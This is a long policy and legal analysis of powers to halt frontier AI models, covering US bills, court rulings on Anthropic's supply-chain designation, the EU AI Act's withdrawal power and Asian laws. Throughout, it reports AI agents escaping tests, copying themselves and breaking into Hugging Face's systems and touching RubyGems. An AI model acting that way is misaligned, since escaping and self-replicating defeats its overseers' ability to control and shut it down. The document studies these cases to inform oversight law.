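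Mowshowitz argues that the Hugging Face intrusion shows the threshold is too high, since the attack caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. But the bills' threshold depends on how much harm a model *could* cause, so officials could cite an intrusion that did little damage as evidence of a larger danger. For reporting, the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours of realising what its agents had done. Mowshowitz's concern is reasonable for halts, though, because in July nobody could have said with confidence that those agents posed a material risk of killing 50 people. Cimino accepts that it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

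Other critics think a law should not single out models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. An AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A rule based only on the number of training operations can therefore miss a dangerous system, and a regulator may struggle to keep the threshold up to date.

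The FRONTIER Act partly follows this advice, since its two upper tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending, and its evaluators examine the developer's practices as well as its models. But the emergency power still requires a model above 10^26 operations, so it would not cover an agent built from several smaller ones. Replacing the compute threshold with a list of large developers would solve that problem but miss small developers. In either case, a halt order has to specify what should stop, because an order against a whole company would also shut down its harmless models. The bill's provision for restricting particular uses and means of access is a sensible answer, since an official could cut off a dangerous tool and leave the model running.

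### Which state laws would survive

President Trump has asked for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 state regimes, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order that seeks a "minimally burdensome" standard, according to WLF (2026). Technology groups say that differing state rules make compliance expensive, while most Democrats oppose weakening the protections that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

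The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan faced significant pushback over it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state law made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no expiry date. It would cover state duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target developers.

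The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws it refers to. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, these laws centre on safety frameworks that developers must adopt and publish. They also require incident reports or audits, but none gives a state official a dedicated power to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act is stricter in some respects, such as incident reporting, for which SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days.

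A state could still obtain a halt through its courts, which can order a defendant to stop harmful conduct under general law. Mowshowitz reports a similar effort by eight states suing OpenAI, which have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. The FRONTIER Act does not obviously prevent such orders, because its exclusive emergency power binds only federal officials and its override does not mention suspensions.

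Calvin points to a provision in AEGIS that seems meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model to avert imminent catastrophic harm. Because the bar in federal court is high, this could leave nobody able to act in a case where a state judge could act today.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, accuses Anthropic of not meeting its own standard. Anthropic had said in its June framework that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Bores considers the draft weaker than both the framework and some state laws. Cimino replied that the draft favours state powers where the text is ambiguous and preserves liability under state common law. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down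 a model. That would address part of Calvin's objection, but requiring developers to be able to shut down a model does not give state courts the power to order a shutdown.

### Prospects in Congress

Trump does not want a new regulator. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

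The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, the date on Anthropic's draft, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These might help a company notice a dangerous model earlier, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so it gives nobody the power to halt a model against the developer's wishes.

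John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has drafted a third proposal, a bill on catastrophic risks, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. A Newsquawk headline relaying the political newsletter Punchbowl attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic, but the headline is thin evidence and gives no details of the disagreements.

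Lau and colleagues report that Trahan spent November revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. That would remove the main Democratic objection, but also the single national rule, which was much of what the bill offered Republicans and the industry. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

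Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they will not have enough seats to override a veto on their own. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Ending a Senate filibuster would take only four Republican senators. Trahan therefore has to choose between a bill that satisfies her own party and one that Trump might sign.

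Meanwhile, states are free to legislate. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and any new state laws would give the industry more reason to want a federal standard. Developers may then accept a stronger halt power in exchange for a single set of rules.

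## Whether a halt order would survive in American courts

A developer that stands to lose billions of dollars from a halt order has a strong reason to sue, so a power that Congress grants is only useful if judges uphold it. The closest rulings so far come from Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk in March 2026, in which the two courts disagreed. Together with older cases on encryption software and coal mines, these rulings suggest that an order to withdraw a hosted model would probably survive if Congress had clearly authorised it. An order to remove weights that are already public would be the least likely to survive.

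### Two rulings on one dispute

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, had not given proper notice, and had exceeded the statute. The government's conduct undercut its claim to fear sabotage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before the ban, and his department was still negotiating a contract with the company just after it.

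On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. The statute in the California case requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a line quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

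The courts split over the statutes because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. The appeals court attributed the ban to a contract dispute, found no retaliation, and thought a hearing after the ban was enough. Either ruling could still be overturned. Axios expected the government to appeal in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely agree to, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

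Both cases concern the government's wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A halt order controls what a company may do for everyone else, so judges may require a stronger justification. They may also take a long time. Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. Lin blocked the measures before her within 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation and took 200 days to decide, even on an expedited schedule. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the D.C. Circuit's pace, a 45-day halt would end long before the ruling.

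### Free speech

The First Amendment matters most when an order stops someone from publishing. In the 1990s American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. A trial court agreed in 1996 that his code was speech, and an appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision.

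*Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, and the panel had ruled only on source code, which programmers read and write. It expressly left open whether object code, the version a machine runs, is speech, so Mark and Scher (2025) overstate the ruling when they say in *Governing AI R&D* that the court rejected that idea. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This is plausible because nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers, although a researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a stronger claim to protection than a company that keeps them on its servers.

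A court may be able to uphold a halt order without deciding whether a model is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that even object code could be speech, but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Because the order was aimed at what the program did, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important public interest and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. That reasoning fits well with a halt based on a model's ability to hack or copy itself, but not with one based on the political views in its output.

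Whether a model's outputs count as protected speech is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But the judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output, and the case later settled without an appeal on the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, but not to give the model rights of its own. Customers might then sue over a model's withdrawal, but their case would be weaker if similar models stayed available.

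The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also favours the government. The justices unanimously upheld a law that would shut down an app with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. They assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, because the government's concern about data collection did not depend on what users said. However, Congress wrote that law and named the app in it, and an agency acting alone could expect less deference.

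An order to delay a release also raises the problem of prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think a licensing process for releases would probably still survive because of its procedural safeguards. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If judges treated publishing weights as speech and applied this rule, the AEGIS draft would fit it much better than the FRONTIER Act, because AEGIS makes the Commerce Department persuade a judge, while FRONTIER leaves the developer to sue.

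A halt order would be even harder to defend once a model's weights are published. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. An order to remove weights that thousands of people have downloaded would meet the same difficulty, because it would restrict the developer, and perhaps websites that host copies, without removing the danger. The government could still argue that closing the main source slows the spread, but that argument is most convincing in the first hours after publication.

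### Acting first and hearing the developer afterwards

The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee normally requires notice and a chance to object before the government takes away liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. A developer with a model already in service has more at stake than one still waiting for permission. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state when any entitlement to develop a model begins.

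The best precedent for a halt order comes from coal mining. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld federal inspectors' power to stop a mine at once if they found an imminent danger to the public, because operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Operators could ask for temporary relief and expect an answer within five days.

The later hearing must be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer without a hearing after his horse failed a drug test, but objected that the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank official, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. A licensed evaluator's finding could give similar assurance that a halt is not one official's arbitrary decision. Under these cases, the FRONTIER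 Act's hearing, with a decision by day 40, would probably be prompt enough, especially if an evaluator had made a referral.

The district court in California concluded that Anthropic should have had a hearing first because the Pentagon had made a factual mistake. The Pentagon feared that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running in the department's systems, which the company could have quickly explained at a hearing. This also limits halt orders in practice, since one sent only to Anthropic would leave those military copies running.

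The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used an emergency power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It acted under a statute that allows immediate safety orders "with or without notice", and cited new satellite data and evidence from the second crash site. A day earlier, it had said there was no basis for grounding the aircraft. The ban lasted 20 months and ended when the FAA specified the necessary changes to software and pilot training.

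The grounding is weaker as a legal precedent, because Boeing recommended it and no court had to rule on a contested order. The FAA also approves every aircraft design in advance, and it had two wrecks as evidence, while an AI regulator might have only test results. Aviation law does offer a useful model for review, though. If the FAA suspends an operator's certificate in an emergency, the operator has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines but sends the request to the Secretary who issued the order.

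### When the evidence is secret

Some of the evidence for a halt order may be secret. Officials may have learned from spies that a foreign government has stolen the model, or may not want to reveal how they got past its safeguards. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered by the president to give up wind farms near a naval site should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. According to the Northern District of California, the D.C. Circuit applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon list.

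The appeals court that covers California went further in *Al Haramain* (2012), a case about a charity's frozen assets. It said the government should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. Either option would usually work for a halt order. Much of the evidence would concern the developer's own product, so the company could repeat a test if officials explained how they ran it. Secrecy would be a weak reason for withholding everything, as it was in Anthropic's case, where the government eventually filed its entire record publicly.

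A judge can read classified material without showing it to the company, but a ruling that depends on it is easier to challenge. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record alone. Officials would be wise to build a case that does not need classified evidence where they can.

### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so unpublished weights probably qualify. A developer who won such a claim would normally receive money but the order would stand. For a leading model, the compensation could be large enough to make officials hesitate.

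A short pause is unlikely to count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that judges should weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the measure. A developer under a long suspension would have a serious argument that land keeps its value while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. But in *Lucas* (1992), the Court said that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulation to sometimes make those goods worthless.

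A developer would have its best claim to compensation if the government ordered it to delete a model, since nothing would remain to return. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government took raisins from farmers. But the government was taking those raisins for itself, whereas nobody acquires a deleted model. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order owners to cut down diseased cedars that threatened apple orchards, without paying for the trees. In *McCutchen* (2021), a federal appeals court denied compensation to people who had to destroy or surrender bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, because machine guns were already illegal when they bought the devices. Congress would therefore be safer passing a halt law before developers train the models it might apply to.

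The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already required companies to delete algorithms. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. The company had 90 days to delete the resulting algorithms and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Orders against the diet company WW and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required deletion. These companies agreed to their orders, so the cases are little evidence of whether a court would uphold such an order if a developer objected. The orders also rested on misuse of personal data, which a dangerous model may not involve.

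The sworn statement makes lying risky, but it doesn't guard against honest mistakes. OpenAI overlooked a saved version of its research model until 29 July, so an executive could have sworn in good faith on 25 July that everything was off.

### Authority and reasons

The most serious legal challenge to a halt under existing law would be a claim that Congress never granted the power. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic or political importance. In 2021 the Court used similar reasoning to end a national ban on evictions during the pandemic that health officials had based on a 1944 statute. In February 2026 the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Mark and Scher conclude that restrictions on AI models will need new legislation.

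The government would answer that judges read national security statutes more generously, and the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" supports that answer. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. An official who wants to halt a model should not have to depend on winning an argument about how to read a statute.

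An agency needs to give reasons for a halt order even when its authority is clear. Courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and they generally judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that the California court reviewed. The June letter to Anthropic came with no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes, although officials pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Export law largely exempts such letters from ordinary administrative review, but not from every challenge. Discussing the statute in the California case, Lawfare points out that constitutional claims generally survive a limit on review unless Congress clearly excludes them, and that such a limit does not protect officials who act entirely outside the statute.

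These rules affect the four main kinds of order differently.

| Order | Main weakness in court | The government's best answer | Prospects with a clear statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Users are not yet exposed, so urgency is harder to prove | The order restricts computing and leaves the developer free to publish its ideas | Good after a hearing, less certain without one |
| Delay a release | A court may see a prior restraint, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights | The delay is short and a judge reviews it promptly | Good for a hosted model, uncertain for open weights |
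| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer and its customers lose something they already have | The danger is present, and the developer can restore the service later | Good in a real emergency |
| Remove published weights | Other people hold copies and have their own speech rights | Early removal slows the spread | Poor once copies are widespread |

### Drafting an order that judges would uphold

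Congress would do best to name each of these orders separately, so that no official has to interpret a power over releases broadly to stop a training run. The trigger should describe what a model can do or has done, because a test based on the developer's motives would invite a dispute about loyalty. The Anthropic rulings show how much can depend on one verb. An exception for research papers and algorithms would remove the strongest free-speech claims.

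The official should sign written findings before the order takes effect, and explain why a narrower measure would not work. The developer should receive the unclassified evidence with the order, and a cleared lawyer should see the rest. If there is no time for advance notice, a body independent of the official should review the emergency within about five days, and the halt should lapse after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the government should have to start the court case itself.

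The order also has to say exactly what must stop. In *LabMD* (2018), an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because it was unclear what would satisfy the order. An order to "make the model safe" would fail for the same reason. An order to "disable network access for these versions until an evaluator finds no unauthorised copying in a specified test" would give the company and the court something to check, and the developer would know how to get its model back online. Such conditions are rare. Perez surveyed 40 instruments on AI governance in the United States, Europe and Asia, found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and found none that fully covered what a company must preserve or when it may restart.

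Finally, the developer should have to store the weights securely and let inspectors check its inventory of copies. Deletion should come only after a full hearing, because a court cannot reverse it as it can a suspension.

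## The European Commission's power to withdraw a model, and similar powers in Asia

The European Union already has the kind of power that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission require developers of general-purpose AI models to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission is not known to have used this power. Vietnam, South Korea and China also have laws that let officials stop an AI system or service.

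Perez found binding stopping requirements in seven of the forty instruments he surveyed. Of these, only Article 93 applies to the general-purpose models that other products are built on. He counted a provision if it lets an authority order a stop, or if it requires a company to carry one out or build in the means to do so. He also counted orders to end a violation if obeying them might mean taking a service offline. He left out measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

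The seven are the AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. This count is generous, because the California law only makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. But seven out of forty also understates how much the law covers, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve more are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of them voluntary.

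### From a suspicion to a withdrawal

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They must test their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The risks they must address include loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

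A case against such a model could go through six steps:

1. The AI Office suspects a problem. It may learn of one from a developer's incident report, or through the complaint and whistleblower tools described by Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
2. The office asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
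3. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also use an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk.
4. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.
5. The Commission requests a measure under Article 93. It can ask the developer to meet its basic duties, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
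6. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, and the developer can go to the EU's courts.

The Act calls the fifth step a request, but because refusal can bring a fine, it works as a halt order.

The Commission does not have to take every step. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 93*, the dialogue is optional, and only a request for safeguards requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is the strongest measure, but it has a looser condition: it must only be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission could therefore argue that it may withdraw a model before evaluating it. Judges would still expect evidence that a milder measure would not work, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

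Article 93 has no emergency procedure. It sets no deadline for the developer to comply, no expiry date for the measure and no conditions for bringing the model back. The FRONTIER Act would specify both the expiry date and the conditions for bringing the model back.

### What refusal would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

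Above that level, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of worldwide revenue. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would take about 55 days to earn that much there. If it expected a withdrawal to last longer, it could lose less money by ignoring the request and paying the fine, unless the Commission fined it again.

The fine could also come years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose one. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Developers could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

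A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and a withdrawal request would probably count as one because refusing it carries a penalty. Filing the case does not suspend the measure, but the developer can ask the judges to suspend it while they consider the case. EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Developers therefore have an earlier chance of review than they would under the FRONTIER Act.

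### Self-replication in the Code of Practice

The AI Act's text on general-purpose models is short, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. An appendix to the Code defines loss of control as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication among the possible sources of this risk, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

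The Code does not ban self-replication. If a signatory's model copies itself in a test, the company must assess the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has promised under Measure 4.2 to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The Code leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to lose from a withdrawal, whereas Russell's proposal would have removed such a model from the market automatically.

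Signatories have also promised to reassess risks after a serious incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that the AI Office check whether companies are keeping such promises. He also wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the fault. This would be particularly useful against self-replication, because a model with no network access cannot set up a copy on a rented server.

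### Models that are not on the market

A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Commission probably could not have used Article 93 against it.

The narrow reading is based on the phrase "making available on the market". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of this phrase as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. On this reading, the Commission cannot withdraw a model that has never been on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

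Article 2(8) of the Act is a bigger obstacle, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. The definition of systemic risk supports his position, since it includes foreseeable harm to public safety as well as harm from a model's wide use. Article 2(8)'s exemption for testing also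 excludes testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers are certainly acting in the real world. But that exclusion was written for planned trials rather than accidental escapes.

The Commission's reading is weakest for a prototype that will never be sold. It is most convincing for a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe, because safety work that starts only at release may come too late. For such a model, the Commission could ask for safeguards during training, under the part of Article 93 that doesn't mention the market.

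Even if judges accepted the broad reading, a withdrawal would do little to limit internal use. The developer could comply by keeping the model off the European market while continuing to train and use it in the United States. Pandit points out that a company can also get around an order by saying that it has shut down the model and is now using a different one.

### The stop button and the recall

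Article 14 of the AI Act separately requires a stop button for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that a person can halt it in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system assigns someone to oversee it and decide when to press the button. Public authorities cannot press it or order anyone else to do so.

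This arrangement makes sense because a hospital employee watching a system can see it fail and stop it within seconds, while an official in Brussels would learn of the failure from a report. But the employee can stop only the hospital's own use, and the same system may keep running in a hundred other hospitals.

National authorities can intervene more widely if they find that a system poses a risk. They first tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and step in themselves only if the operator does not act adequately. The stop-button rules don't apply yet either. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

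The word "recall" comes from the same body of product law. The Act defines recalling an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer of a hosted model can do the equivalent by cutting off access. If the developer has published the weights, it can do little more than remove them from its own download page.

An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's safety duties, as *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes on the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The Commission could therefore order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it. However, none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey is addressed to the websites that host and distribute copies of models.

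### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

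The office's requests went beyond the summer's break-outs, but on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about them, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. By then, more than three months had passed since OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software.

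Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. That process is reasonable for a model with a lasting fault, but far too slow for an attack in progress, such as the one in July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for three days.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, and both Benifei and Pandit say it needs more people and expertise. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it need not rely on developers' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it also needs access to the models. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the American government had restricted abroad.

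This could make an Article 92 evaluation difficult in the cases where it matters most. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access to its model. But in his June letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties if it gave any foreigner access to two of its models without a licence. If the American government did this again, the developer could not obey both it and the Commission, and the EU's evaluators would probably have to wait.

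### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Officials in these three countries can act on different grounds and against different things.

| Law | Who may order a stop | On what grounds | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | State agencies | A serious incident | The AI system, by temporary suspension or recall |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020 revision) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The system and the services it provides |
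| South Korea's AI framework act (2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of the act, found by an investigation | Whatever breaches the act, possibly a whole service |
| China's rules on generative AI services (2023) | The relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The service |
| China's rules on human-like AI services (2026) | The relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | The service |

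Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law in assigning responsibilities. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while users must record and report what happened. State agencies can require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail, which national authorities in the EU generally cannot do.

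Vietnam's law is less useful before anyone has been harmed. Officials can act on a risk of serious harm only against systems already running when the law took effect, and only during a transition period. That period ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. Agencies can suspend newer systems only after a serious incident, so they might not be able to suspend a model that had copied itself without doing damage.

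South Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency kill switch. If people's lives are in imminent danger, the head of any central agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that never built one might cite that as good cause. No particular agency is responsible for using the power, so in an emergency each agency might expect another to act.

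The 2026 act does little to fix this. It requires developers to manage risks and respond to safety accidents, but not to be able to shut a system down. The minister can order a company to end a violation only after an investigation. The act mentions the earlier shutdown clause only once, in a provision that funds research into how to make the clause work, more than five years after it became law.

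China's powers were designed mainly to control information. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to make corrections. The internet regulator can also have other state bodies take technical measures against services offered from abroad. Chinese officials can therefore cut off a foreign service without its developer's cooperation, although the model would keep running elsewhere.

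The rules for human-like interactive services, in force since July 2026, deal more directly with safety. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other duty to preserve evidence in the laws already in force. But the rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that writes software or hacks computers. The maximum fine, for cases that harm people's lives or health, is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), and an order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

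None of these rules makes loss of control a ground for stopping a model. In May 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee did address loss of control, in ethics and safety guidelines that have no legal force. They call on companies to "maintain human control" and on service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms". Before a generative AI service can register, regulators assess it against a different document from the same committee. That document requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day, but does not require them to be able to halt the model.

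## Tests of whether models can copy themselves

To halt a model for copying itself, a regulator would need evidence, and nearly all of it so far comes from laboratory tests. Their results range from complete failure to success in every run, and the tests differ mainly in what they measured.

Tests of ability measure how often a model succeeds in copying itself when told to, and tests of tendency check whether it copies itself when given some other job. A model that has only the ability is dangerous mainly when somebody tells it to spread, while one that also has the tendency could spread against its developer's wishes.

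### One skill at a time

In 2023, METR, the non-profit that later investigated OpenAI's agents, ran some of the earliest tests. It gave simple agents tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. Like most later tests, these measured what agents were able to do.

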